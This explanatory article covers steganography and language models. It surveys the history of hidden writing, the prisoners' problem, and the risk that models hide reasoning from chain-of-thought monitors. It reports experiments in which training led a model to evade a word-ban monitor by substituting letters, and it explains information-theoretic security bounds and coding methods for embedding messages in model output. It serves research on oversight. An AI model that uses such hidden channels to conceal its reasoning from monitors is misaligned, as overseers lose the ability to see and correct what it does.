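# Steganography in language models: hidden meaning in visible text, and whether models could learn to write it

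## What is steganography, and what would count as it in a language model?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a picture, a sound recording or a page of text, so that people who see it have no reason to suspect a message. The name comes from Greek roots meaning "covered writing". When the message is hidden in text, researchers use "cover text" to mean either a particular innocent text or the kind of innocent text being imitated. The "stegotext" is the text that contains the hidden message and looks like cover text. The sender and receiver usually share a key, which is secret information needed to extract the message.

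Spies, prisoners and lovers used steganography long before computer security researchers studied it. It now matters for language models because many of them write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. Developers read that reasoning, or have a second program read it, to catch a model that is working towards something it should not. If a model could hide one line of reasoning inside another, this check would fail and nobody would notice. Experiments can test whether any model can do this, but the answer also depends on what counts as steganography, and researchers have used the term for rather different things.

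### Hiding a message and scrambling one

Encryption, the more familiar kind of secret writing, scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. It hides the message's content but not its existence. *Information Hiding*, a survey of the field by Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), gives the example of an encrypted email from a known drug dealer to somebody not yet under suspicion. Police who notice the email learn that the two are in contact, even if they can't read it. The survey also cites John Wilkins, who in 1641 still preferred hiding messages to encrypting them because it arouses less suspicion.

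A cipher fails when an outsider reads the message, but steganography fails as soon as an outsider has good grounds to think a hidden message exists, even if nobody ever works out its content. As the cryptographer Christian Cachin puts it in Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, "Steganography hides the presence of the message". A sender can use both by encrypting the message first and then hiding the result.

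Digital watermarking is closely related to steganography. A watermark is also hidden in a picture or a text, but it is meant to identify an owner or an origin. It can do this even when everyone knows it is there, but it has to survive attempts to remove it.

### Four old cases

Herodotus tells two stories about physically hidden messages. Histiaeus shaved the head of his most trusted slave, tattooed a message on the scalp and sent him off once the hair had grown back. Demaratus, a Greek at the Persian court, scraped the wax off a writing tablet, wrote a warning of Xerxes' invasion on the wood and covered it with wax again, so that the tablet looked blank to the guards on the road. According to Petitcolas and colleagues, it almost fooled the recipient too, which shows why the sender and receiver need to agree beforehand on where to look.

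An acrostic hides a message in the visible text itself. In the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, an anonymous book that Aldus Manutius published in 1499, the first letters of the 38 chapters spell "Poliam frater Franciscus Columna peramavit", or "Brother Francesco Colonna passionately loves Polia". *The information hiding homepage* notes that Colonna was a monk and still alive at the time. The acrostic works because every chapter has to begin with some letter, the story leaves the choice of letter open, and an ordinary reader has no reason to care which one it is.

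A message hidden in the choice of words is easily lost when someone rewords the text. During the First World War, a censor changed a cablegram from "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased" and sent it on. The reply was "Is Father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept the visible meaning but removed whatever the sender had agreed to signal with the word "dead". Researchers now call this paraphrasing, and it is still one of the main defenses against text with something hidden in it.

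The fourth case is a book, the *Steganographia*, which the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote in three parts around 1499. It appears to teach readers how to send messages over long distances with the help of spirits, and its opening chapters are named after the spirits Pamersiel, Padiel and Camuel. Contemporaries believed this was its real subject and accused Trithemius of dealing with demons. A key printed with the first two parts in 1606 showed that the incantations were cover text. Taking every other letter of every other word reveals instructions for secret writing. The third part had no such key, and most scholars continued to treat it as magic until the 1990s, when Thomas Ernst and Jim Reeds independently deciphered the messages hidden in it. In *Solved*, Reeds (1998) concluded that historians had weaker evidence than they thought for counting Trithemius among the founders of Renaissance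 occultism.

Trithemius went further than the acrostic in the *Hypnerotomachia*, which hides a name in the chapter openings. Much of his *Steganographia* is a text on one subject that also serves as a text on another. (The political philosopher Leo Strauss later argued that many philosophers wrote for two audiences in a related way, without any cipher.) A book about spirits was an odd disguise, since it would have aroused suspicion in 1499. The Church put it on its index of forbidden books in 1609, three years after the key had appeared.

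All these tricks fail once the enemy knows about them, as when guards learn to scrape off the wax. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set a stricter rule for ciphers, that they should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about the method except the key. Petitcolas and colleagues apply this rule to steganography. They tentatively define a system as secure if an opponent who understands it fully, but lacks the key, can find no evidence of a hidden message, or even grounds for suspicion. Cachin had already expressed the idea of "no evidence" mathematically in 1998.

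### The prisoners' problem

The standard illustration of steganography comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who described it in 1983. A warden is about to lock two accomplices in cells far apart, after which they can communicate only by letters that his agents carry. He knows they want to plan an escape, but he allows the letters on condition that he can read them, because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept because they would otherwise have no contact at all. They must now write letters that carry the plan but look harmless to the warden. Simmons called this way of communicating in full view of the warden a "subliminal channel".

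Simmons's scenario fits language models in two ways. In the more obvious one, one model writes a text, a second model receives it, and a monitor acts as the warden. The monitor is a person or another model that reads the text for signs of trouble. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup and explicitly identifies its "auditor" as Simmons's warden.

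In the other version, a single model both writes and reads the hidden message. A model reads back its own text as it writes, so an early passage can carry information to a later one. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model passing information to its future self. The key can then be any habit of reading and writing that the model picked up in training and the monitor does not share, so no password is needed.

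The prisoners can work out their plan in their cells and use the letters only to communicate it, so they don't have to reason on the page, where the warden would see it. Whether a language model has a similar advantage depends on how it computes.

### How a language model writes, and who reads it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. After "The soup was", for example, "hot" might get 30 percent, "good" 20, "cold" 9, and thousands of other tokens almost nothing. A program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the process with the longer text. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that because different words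 are valid at each step, the choice between them can carry hidden information while the text still sounds natural. A language model has such a choice at many of its words, far more often than Colonna, who had one per chapter.

The model turns a text into a distribution by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a fixed stack of layers. People cannot simply read these activations. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it allows only a limited number of sequential steps. A problem that needs a long series of steps, each depending on the last, may not fit in one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as text for the next pass to use.

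A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. At first, users prompted models to reason in words before answering. Developers have since trained models to produce such text at length because it improves results on hard problems. An outsider can also monitor the text. The monitor can be very simple, such as a program that searches for forbidden words, or it can be another language model told to look for anything suspicious.

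A model can do short calculations in its activations without showing them in its text. As far as anyone knows, long calculations have to pass through the text it writes.

Two kinds of training matter for what follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model worked examples and train it to imitate them. This can teach a hidden code directly, if somebody first writes examples that use the code. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, did so with 2,000 examples for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. In reinforcement learning there are no examples to copy. The model produces its own outputs, and training strengthens whichever ones earn a reward. Skaf and colleagues used a reward of the form

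r = r_task − p_CoT

where the first term pays for a correct answer and the second is a penalty for certain words in the chain of thought. The highest total goes to a model that still gets the answer right and no longer writes the words. The formula is indifferent to how the model manages this, and that is why people worry about hidden reasoning as a by-product of training that nobody intended.

### One puzzle, five behaviors

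Suppose a user asks a model how to water tomatoes, and the model also has a small puzzle to solve. A lamp is off. Somebody presses the switch, waits, presses, presses again, and waits. Is the lamp on at the end? Each press flips the lamp, so its states after the five steps are on, on, off, on, and on, and the answer is yes. A monitor flags any sign that the model is working on the puzzle. The example is invented, but several experiments use puzzles like it. The names for most of the behaviors below come from *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026).

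Steganographic messaging means hiding information that the writer already has. For example, someone might tell the model that the lamp ends up on. The model then writes sensible advice about tomatoes, in which one choice of wording stands for "on" to a receiver who knows to look for it. If the prompt instead contained all five states of the lamp and the model hid all five, that would still be messaging, because the model wouldn't be solving any part of the puzzle in the text.

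Encoded reasoning means working through the problem in writing that outsiders can see is odd but cannot read. The model writes "vek vek dro vek vek", using one nonsense word for the lamp's state after each step, and looks at the last word to work out the next. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a real case, in which a model was fine-tuned to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet, so the text is obviously not ordinary English.

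Steganographic reasoning combines the two. The model writes five sentences about tomatoes. Some unremarkable feature of each sentence records the state of the lamp, and the model reads that feature to compute the state it records in the next sentence. The model is using the gardening advice as a scratchpad, as if the prisoners were working out their plan in the letters themselves while the warden read along.

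Unfaithful reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but it involves no code. Suppose the monitor now allows mentions of lamps, and the user has remarked in passing that the lamp is surely on. The model writes out step-by-step reasoning in plain English and concludes that the lamp is on. Every sentence it writes may be true, but the answer came from the user's remark, not from these steps.

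Latent computation leaves no trace in the text. The model follows the lamp through all five steps in its activations and then writes "yes", with or without some honest gardening advice first. This need not be deceptive. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, lists lower cost and faster answers among the reasons developers pursue them. Skaf and colleagues use the term "internalized reasoning" for cases where a model does its silent work during the forward passes that produce a chain of thought, so that having some text there helps even though the particular words do not matter. They call a chain of thought "vacuous" if it gives no help at all.

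The five differ partly in how the text looks and partly in what would happen if someone reworded it before the model finished.

| Behavior | What the monitor sees | Effect of replacing the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | Tomato advice | The receiver loses the message |
| Encoded reasoning | Nonsense words | The model loses its place and has to guess |
| Steganographic reasoning | Tomato advice | The model loses its place and has to guess |
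| Unfaithful reasoning | A plain account of the lamp | The answer stays the same |
| Latent computation | Anything, or nothing | The answer stays the same |

Real cases don't always fit neatly into the table. A model can work out the first few states of the lamp in its activations and then write them in order into the tomato advice, one per sentence. The stegotext would look like steganographic reasoning but would be messaging, because the model never needed to read the states back. Schulz and colleagues suspect that several of their models did this. Many models can work through five steps in their activations, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the states it wrote. Experimenters therefore compare that answer with the one the same model gives when it can't write anything first, use longer or harder puzzles, or corrupt one recorded state and check whether the error carries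 through to the final answer.

The choice of remedy also depends on these distinctions. A monitor that spots odd text can flag "vek vek dro", but for the tomato advice it would need paraphrasing or something better. No monitor can find the lamp by reading a text that doesn't contain it.

### The dispute over the word

Other authors use these names quite differently. Roger and Greenblatt define encoded reasoning as one use of steganography, in which a model hides its intermediate steps in the text it generates. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, instead treats steganography as one form of encoded reasoning. Anwar and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably. Schulz and colleagues (2026) treat the two as mutually exclusive. Someone reading these papers together can easily mistake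 a finding about nonsense words for one about meaning hidden in ordinary text, such as advice about tomatoes.

The widest definition in use comes from Skaf and colleagues, who call a piece of reasoning steganographic to a particular monitor if the monitor does not detect it and it is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses the specific tokens to solve the task. In one of their experiments, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips, and training penalized the words "Heads" and "Tails". In successful runs the model wrote other letters instead, in one case "R" and "L". The monitor was a list of forbidden strings, so it did not flag "R". When the experimenters planted a fixed letter at the start of the reasoning, accuracy fell from 98 percent to about 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both conditions held, so Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic.

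Artem Karpov, who has written a series of posts on hidden reasoning, replies that there is no covered writing here, because the letters are in full view. Anyone can see that they stand for something, and could stop the model halfway to ask what. Karpov calls this ciphered reasoning, in which the hiding is visible, and reserves "steganography" for text that looks innocuous and needs a special way of reading. He would also exclude two other kinds of case. If a model that assesses loan applications learns to describe one group of applicants in a slightly more doubtful tone, it is dog-whistling, since its words keep their usual meaning. If a model invents reasons for skipping a test it was supposed to write, it is gaslighting, and its text has no secret content.

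Karpov's narrower definition is closer to the historical one, since Simmons's warden reads the letters rather than checking them against a list of forbidden strings. Under Skaf and colleagues' definition, even a synonym counts as steganography if the monitor is crude enough. In another of their experiments, the model got past a ban on the multiplication sign by writing "times". Their definition does have the advantage of specifying the monitor, which Karpov's does not. They acknowledge that what escapes one monitor may not escape a stronger one, and for a developer who has only the weak monitor, the failure is real whatever it is called. But it is weak evidence of whether a model could hide its reasoning from an attentive reader, which is the fear that makes the subject interesting.

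The narrower usage seems to be becoming more common. Schulz's 2025 definition requires text that reads like normal, coherent language on a seemingly unrelated subject, and it explicitly excludes the reuse of ordinary words in an invented language. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, uses a separate category, linguistic drift, for reasoning that slides into clipped grammar, mixed languages or private jargon, and includes a request to stop calling this steganography. Drift can make a chain of thought unreadable even when none of the text is a disguise.

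An innocent look may not be enough either. Karpov applies Kerckhoffs's rule to models: if the monitor can run the same model on the same text and get it to say what the text means, the message isn't hidden. The decoding method would have to be inaccessible to the monitor, either in a private key or in some part of the model's training that questioning does not bring out.

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure steganography by who can use a text, rather than by whether it looks abnormal. Judging a chain of thought abnormal requires normal ones for comparison, and to collect those one would already have to know which chains of thought hide nothing. Their test gives the text to an agent that knows the code and to an equally capable agent that does not, and compares how much it improves each agent's decisions. The more the first agent gains over the second, the more steganographic the text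 is. By this measure, "vek vek dro vek vek" qualifies just as the tomato advice does, provided that the second agent cannot work out the code. A perfectly disguised message that improves nobody's decisions scores zero.

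## When is a hidden message undetectable, and how much can a text carry?

Anwar and colleagues designed their test not to need a comparison with innocent text, but the older theory of steganography starts from that comparison. In 1998 Cachin treated the warden in Simmons's prison as a statistician who must decide whether a prisoner wrote a letter in the ordinary way or a hiding method produced it. The letter helps him tell only if the method produces such letters more often, or less often, than a prisoner with nothing to hide.

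### Cachin's definition

Let P_C be the distribution of cover text, meaning the probability of each possible innocent text, and let P_S be the distribution of stegotext over all the messages and keys the sender might use. Cachin measured the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between the two:

D(P_C || P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible text x. The fraction is how many times more likely an innocent writer is to produce the text than the hiding method is, and the logarithm counts this in doublings. A text twice as likely to come from an innocent writer counts as one bit of evidence for innocence, and one half as likely counts as minus one bit. Relative entropy is the average of this count over innocent texts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin called a method with a value of zero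 perfectly secure, because no text then favors either explanation.

Suppose a prisoner ends three letters in four with "Regards" and the rest with "Yours", and the warden knows this habit. The prisoner then hides one bit of an encrypted message in each letter, writing "Regards" for 0 and "Yours" for 1. Encrypted bits look like a series of coin flips, so the two endings now appear equally often.

| Ending | Share of innocent letters | Share of letters with a hidden bit | Log₂ of the ratio | Share × log |
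|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regards | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.585 | 0.439 |
| Yours | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.250 |

The last column adds up to a relative entropy of 0.189 bits. If the prisoner had always used both endings equally often, the same trick would have given zero. Whether a trick is secure therefore depends on how the particular writer writes when there is nothing to hide.

### What a small value means for the warden

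The warden can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the probability that he accuses an innocent writer, and β the probability that he lets a stegotext pass. His verdict depends only on the letter, and reducing a letter to a verdict cannot add evidence that the letter did not contain. The relative entropy between his verdicts on the two kinds of letter is therefore no greater than the relative entropy between the letters themselves:

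(1 − α) · log₂ [(1 − α) / β] + α · log₂ [α / (1 − β)] ≤ D(P_C || P_S)

Now suppose that the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner. Then α is zero, the second term disappears and the first becomes log₂(1/β). Rearranging gives

β ≥ 2^(−D)

At a relative entropy of 0.01 bits, such a warden misses at least 99.3 percent of stegotexts. At one bit he misses at least half, and at ten bits he might miss as few as one in 1,024.

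For the letter endings the bound is 87.7 percent, but the warden actually misses every hidden message, because innocent prisoners use both endings and so neither one proves that a letter hides something. The bound is exact for a method that produces a normal letter 87.7 percent of the time and otherwise produces gibberish that no innocent prisoner would write. Its relative entropy is also 0.189 bits, and the warden catches all of the gibberish and nothing else.

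Most wardens will tolerate a few false accusations, and they read more than one letter. Relative entropy adds up over independent letters, so 0.189 bits for one letter grows to 18.9 for a hundred. An innocent prisoner would end about 75 of those hundred letters with "Regards", and a prisoner hiding messages about 50. A warden who accuses the prisoner whenever the count is below 63 will be wrong less than one percent of the time, whether or not the prisoner is hiding messages. Unless a prisoner's method scores zero, he can write only so many letters before the evidence mounts up.

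### Wardens with limited computing power

Cachin's bound holds even if the warden has unlimited computing power, but for that protection the prisoners need a shared secret that grows with the amount they want to hide. If they keep reusing a short key, a warden with unlimited time can try every key until one turns the letters into a readable plan. In practice, a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many for anyone to try.

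Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, therefore replaced identical distributions with distributions that no efficient test can tell apart. They described security as a game. The warden knows the hiding method and may draw as many innocent texts as he likes. He then gets access to a box that does one of two things every time he uses it. Either it hides the message he gives it, using a key he does not know, or it ignores the message and returns innocent text of the same length. He studies the results and guesses which kind of box he has. His advantage is

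| Pr(he guesses "stegotext" when the box hides messages) − Pr(he guesses "stegotext" when it does not) |

A method is secure if, for every warden who works within a feasible amount of time, this advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer. The warden chooses the hidden messages, so a secure method protects the prisoners even when he has already guessed what they are discussing.

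### Hiding a bit by drawing twice

Hopper and colleagues also gave a method that meets this definition. The sender needs a source of innocent text that can supply as many candidates for the next piece as the sender requests, given everything written so far. A piece might be a word, a sentence or a whole email. The sender and receiver share the key to a pseudorandom function, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every piece. These assignments look random to anyone without the key. Both parties keep a counter that changes the assignments after each piece.

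To send a bit, the sender draws a piece from the source and looks up its assigned value. If the value equals the bit, the sender sends the piece. If not, the sender draws once more from the same point and sends the second piece, whatever its value. The receiver recovers the bits by looking up the value of each piece. Some bits will be wrong, so the sender first encodes the message with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the receiver to correct the errors.

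The security proof first assumes that the assignments really are coin flips. If an innocent writer would produce a given piece with probability p, the sender draws it first with probability p, and its value matches half the time, which contributes p/2 to the probability of sending it. The first draw also fails half the time, whichever piece it was, and the second draw then produces the given piece with probability p, which contributes another p/2. The total is p, the same as for an innocent writer. If a pseudorandom function replaces the coin flips, a warden who could detect a difference could also tell the function from coin flips, which by assumption no efficient method can do.

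The limit of two draws matters because further draws can change how often each text appears. Hopper and colleagues allowed as many draws as the key has bits in an earlier, shorter version of their paper, and corrected this in the full version. In the example of the prisoner with two endings, only "Regards" has the right value for a quarter of the possible assignments, and only "Yours" does for another quarter. A prisoner who kept drawing until the value matched would always write the ending that fits in these cases, and the overall share of "Regards" would fall from 75 percent to 62.5 percent. With two draws, it stays at 75 percent.

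Stopping early causes a high error rate. The second draw helps only if it produces a different piece, so a piece has the right value with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of the chance that the two draws differ. This probability is at most 3/4, so the error rate is at least 1/4. Hopper and colleagues assume that no piece has a probability of 1/2 or more, which keeps the error rate below 3/8. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, even the best code needs more than five pieces for each bit of the message at an error rate of 1/4, and about 22 at 3/8.

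In the 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues described a faster method that hides several bits in one block of text. The sender keeps drawing blocks until one encodes the right bits, and extra bookkeeping prevents the distortion that repeated drawing would cause. Hiding n bits this way takes about 2ⁿ draws, or roughly a thousand for ten bits and a million for twenty. They proved that no method can do much better if it has to work for any kind of cover text and can only sample that text. A sender who can see the probabilities can use more efficient methods.

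Hopper and colleagues showed that, given a suitable source of innocent text, secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, some stegotexts will get past every monitor that works by reading, however intelligent it is.

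### How much a text can carry

An undetectable message still has to fit into the text. The entropy of a choice is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A choice among four equally likely words has two bits of entropy, and a choice with only one possible word has none.

With perfect security, the entropy of the cover text is a ceiling on the message. Let M be a message of random bits, K the key, S the stegotext and C the cover text. Then

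H(M) = H(M | K) ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S) = H(C)

where H(M | K) is the entropy that remains in the message for someone who knows the key. The first two quantities are equal because the sender chose the message independently of the key. The next step holds because the receiver can work out the message from the stegotext and the key, so the message cannot contain more uncertainty than the text does. Knowing the key can only reduce the uncertainty about the text, which gives the second inequality. The last two quantities are equal because perfect security means that stegotext and cover text have the same distribution.

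A text of 200 tokens with two bits of entropy each can therefore carry at most 400 bits. That is 50 characters in ordinary computer text, about the length of a short sentence. The prisoner with two endings broke this limit. The choice between "Regards" and "Yours" has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and the prisoner used it to send a whole one. The excess of 0.189 bits is exactly the relative entropy in the table. (The two agree because the hidden bits made both endings equally likely.)

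Predictable wording has almost no room for a hidden message. After "Paris is the capital of", a model might give "France" a probability of 99 percent. If the remaining one percent all went to a single other word, the entropy of the choice would be about 0.08 bits. To send a full bit at that point, the writer would have to choose the other word half the time, far more often than the model would.

Text from real models can usually hide less than two bits per token. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) reports the entropy of ordinary output from three models with about seven billion parameters each: 0.62 bits per token for Llama 3, 0.82 for Mistral and 1.56 for Qwen2. At these rates, 200 tokens have room for about 120 to 310 bits.

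A minority of a text's tokens supply most of the room for a hidden message. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B reason through problems from a mathematics competition and calculated the entropy at more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for just over half of them, and only a fifth had more than 0.672, still less than one bit. The most predictable tokens completed a word, a piece of code or a formula. The least predictable were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the most predictable 60 percent of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

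A message hidden in a chain of thought would therefore have to be encoded mainly in the choice of what to try next, because the algebra in between leaves no choice. This need not make the reasoning worse, because a perfectly secure method uses the message in place of a random draw and selects each option with the same probability.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant narrows the choice further. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts entropy into an effective number of options for the next token. In the Llama models studied, this training typically cut that number by a factor of two to five, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 options to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.3. The number often kept falling as the text went on, so an answer twice as long may have less than twice the room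 for a hidden message. Unexpected material in the context could raise the number again.

These limits hardly matter for short messages. The five states of the lamp take five bits, or about eight tokens of Llama 3's output, and a 128-bit encryption key takes a little over 200 tokens. Smuggling out a large file is much harder, since 100 kilobytes would need about 1.3 million tokens at the same rate.

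A warden can also reduce how much hidden information gets through by rewriting letters, whether or not he has detected anything. Hopper and colleagues measured his freedom to do this by δ, the largest share of innocent letters that he may turn into the same letter. They showed that a method designed to survive every warden with a given δ can send at most about log₂(1/δ) bits per letter. This limit is one bit when δ is one half, and zero when δ is one, because the warden may then replace every letter with one of his own. A censor who has to preserve the visible meaning, like the one who changed "dead" to "deceased", has less freedom than a warden who can replace every letter, and a secret carried by the meaning would survive his changes.

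### Who knows what innocent text looks like?

All of these results take the distribution of innocent text as given. Drawing twice requires a source that can return to the same point and draw again independently, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their constructions. If the source is a person, memory of the first attempt at a sentence will influence the second, and a real warden could exploit this. Hopper and colleagues add that in many cases the full distribution "has never been characterized". Nobody has a list of every letter a particular prisoner might write and its probability, so the sender cannot be sure of imitating the distribution, and the warden cannot calculate how far a suspicious letter departs from it.

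In the 2009 version, Hopper and colleagues proved that this requirement is unavoidable, because anyone who can hide messages undetectably in a certain kind of text can also produce that kind of text convincingly. Running the hiding method on a random message with a random key produces such a text. So a machine could hide messages perfectly in human letters only if it could write letters just as humans do.

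A fluent language model comes close to matching human writing, but the text it assigns high probability to is not always what a person would write. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) distinguishes between the language model that the sender and receiver share and the natural language that an eavesdropper expects to see. One of its sample texts introduces a leader of North Korea as "the first for nearly a thousand years". The sentence is fluent, but an eavesdropper who knows some Korean history would question whether a person wrote it.

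The difficulty disappears when the innocent text also comes from a language model. The model computes its next-token distribution with an explicit formula, called softmax, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) explains. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the sampling settings can then calculate the exact probability of any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

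P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pang and Bai define cover text as whatever the model would ordinarily write. They assume that the warden has the same model as the sender and lacks only the key. He can calculate every probability that the sender can, but this doesn't help him detect a hidden message if the sender's method reproduces those probabilities.

This works when a program uses an ordinary model's probabilities to hide a message. If the model itself had learned to hide messages, its developers could still calculate the probability of everything it wrote, but those probabilities would already reflect the hiding. The developers would have no probabilities for the same model with nothing to hide to compare them with.

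## How can a program hide a message in a language model's output?

A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, and a separate program uses random numbers to pick a token according to those probabilities. Anyone who controls that program can replace the random numbers with the bits of an encrypted message. Encrypted bits look random, so the tokens still follow the model's probabilities and the text reads much like the model's usual output. The receiver runs the same model over the text to get the same probabilities, then works out which bits led the program to pick each token.

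### A code for four words

Suppose that the text so far is "The soup was" and that the model gives only four words any chance of coming next.

| Next word | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 0 |
| good | 1/4 | 10 |
| cold | 1/8 | 110 |
| thin | 1/8 | 111 |

No code in the table is the beginning of another, so the program can read bits from the left until they match exactly one word. For the message 110010, it reads 110 and writes "cold". If the four candidates for each of the next two words have the same probabilities and codes, it reads 0 and writes the most likely word, then reads 10 and writes the second most likely. The receiver looks up the codes of the three words and joins them to get 110010 back.

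Random bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each. Every word therefore appears exactly as often as it would without a message. The average word carries 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of this distribution and therefore the highest average possible with it.

This is Huffman coding, a standard data compression technique. It works perfectly here only because every probability in the table can be reached by repeatedly halving 1. Real probabilities usually don't fit that pattern. Suppose a model is writing about a café where each guest orders tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. With two options, the codes have to be 0 and 1, so half the guests order coffee. The relative entropy is about 0.12 bits per guest. The prisoner who wrote "Yours" too often made the same mistake.

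### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding, another technique from data compression, reduces the distortion because it doesn't need a whole number of bits for each word. The program reads the entire message as one binary fraction between 0 and 1. A message that begins 01100110, for example, is a number close to 0.4. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible words in proportion to their probabilities and writes the word whose share contains the number. It then divides that share in the same way to choose the next word.

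| Guest | Range to divide | Share for tea | Share for coffee | Program writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | tea |
| Second | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.7 | tea |
| Third | 0 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.343 | 0.343 to 0.49 | coffee |

The receiver makes the same divisions and finds that the number lies between 0.343 and 0.49. Every number from 0.25 up to 0.5 begins with 01 in binary, so the receiver knows the first two bits after three orders and learns the rest from later guests' orders. A random message is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls in the share for tea 70 percent of the time, as it should.

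*Neural Linguistic Steganography* applied this to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which continued news articles while carrying random messages. With the model's probabilities unchanged, the relative entropy between stegotext and ordinary output was only 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats per measurement (a nat is about 1.4 bits). The statistical match was best at around four bits per word, but readers found the sentences as plausible as human ones only at about one bit per word, after the experimenters had made the model favor its most likely words. That adjustment moved the text away from the model's ordinary distribution. GPT-2 was a weak writer, and matching the ordinary distribution should conflict less with convincing readers in current models, whose ordinary output already convinces most people.

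Some distortion remains because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A model's vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, and repeatedly dividing the range among all of them soon uses up the available precision. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) explains that programmers often keep only the most likely tokens, so the others never appear. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) adds that arithmetic coding reuses the same randomness for successive tokens, so it cannot be proved secure.

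### Minimum entropy coupling

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, started instead from the requirement that hiding a message must not change the output distribution at all. They proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it follows a coupling of the encrypted message and the cover text. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for two random quantities, in which the rows add up to one quantity's original probabilities and the columns add up to the other's.

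In the café, the message might be a single random bit and the cover text a single order.

| | Tea | Coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, the program always writes "tea". If the bit is 1, it writes "tea" 40 percent of the time and "coffee" 60 percent of the time. Overall, 70 percent of guests still order tea, so the warden sees nothing unusual. A receiver who reads "coffee" knows that the bit is 1, but reading "tea" only raises the probability of 0 from 50 to 71 percent.

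The amount of information that the word carries about the bit is

I = H(bit) + H(word) − H(bit, word) = 1 + 0.881 − 1.485 ≈ 0.40 bits

where H(bit, word) is the entropy of the four entries inside the table. Security fixes the first two terms, so the sender can gain only by making the third as small as possible. That is why the best table is a minimum entropy coupling. A program that ignored the bit and drew the order at random would also have the right totals, and would be just as secure, but it would carry no information.

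The word falls well short of its limit of 0.88 bits because the table splits one of only two messages between tea and coffee. If the program couples the same word with two bits instead, the table splits only one of four messages, and the word carries about 0.70 bits. Larger blocks usually waste less capacity, but the best table becomes very hard to find. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every case. Fast approximation methods can find a table whose joint entropy is at most one bit above the minimum. Using such a table affects how much the text carries but not its security, because any table with the right totals is perfectly secure.

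For a longer message, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues split the encrypted bits into blocks and repeated the procedure at every token. For each block, the sender's program tracks how probable each possible value is, given the text so far. It couples the most uncertain block with the model's next-token distribution, draws a token from the row for that block's true value, and updates the probabilities. The receiver's program makes the same updates from the tokens alone, until hardly any uncertainty remains. In tests with 80-bit messages, fewer than one bit in a million was decoded incorrectly.

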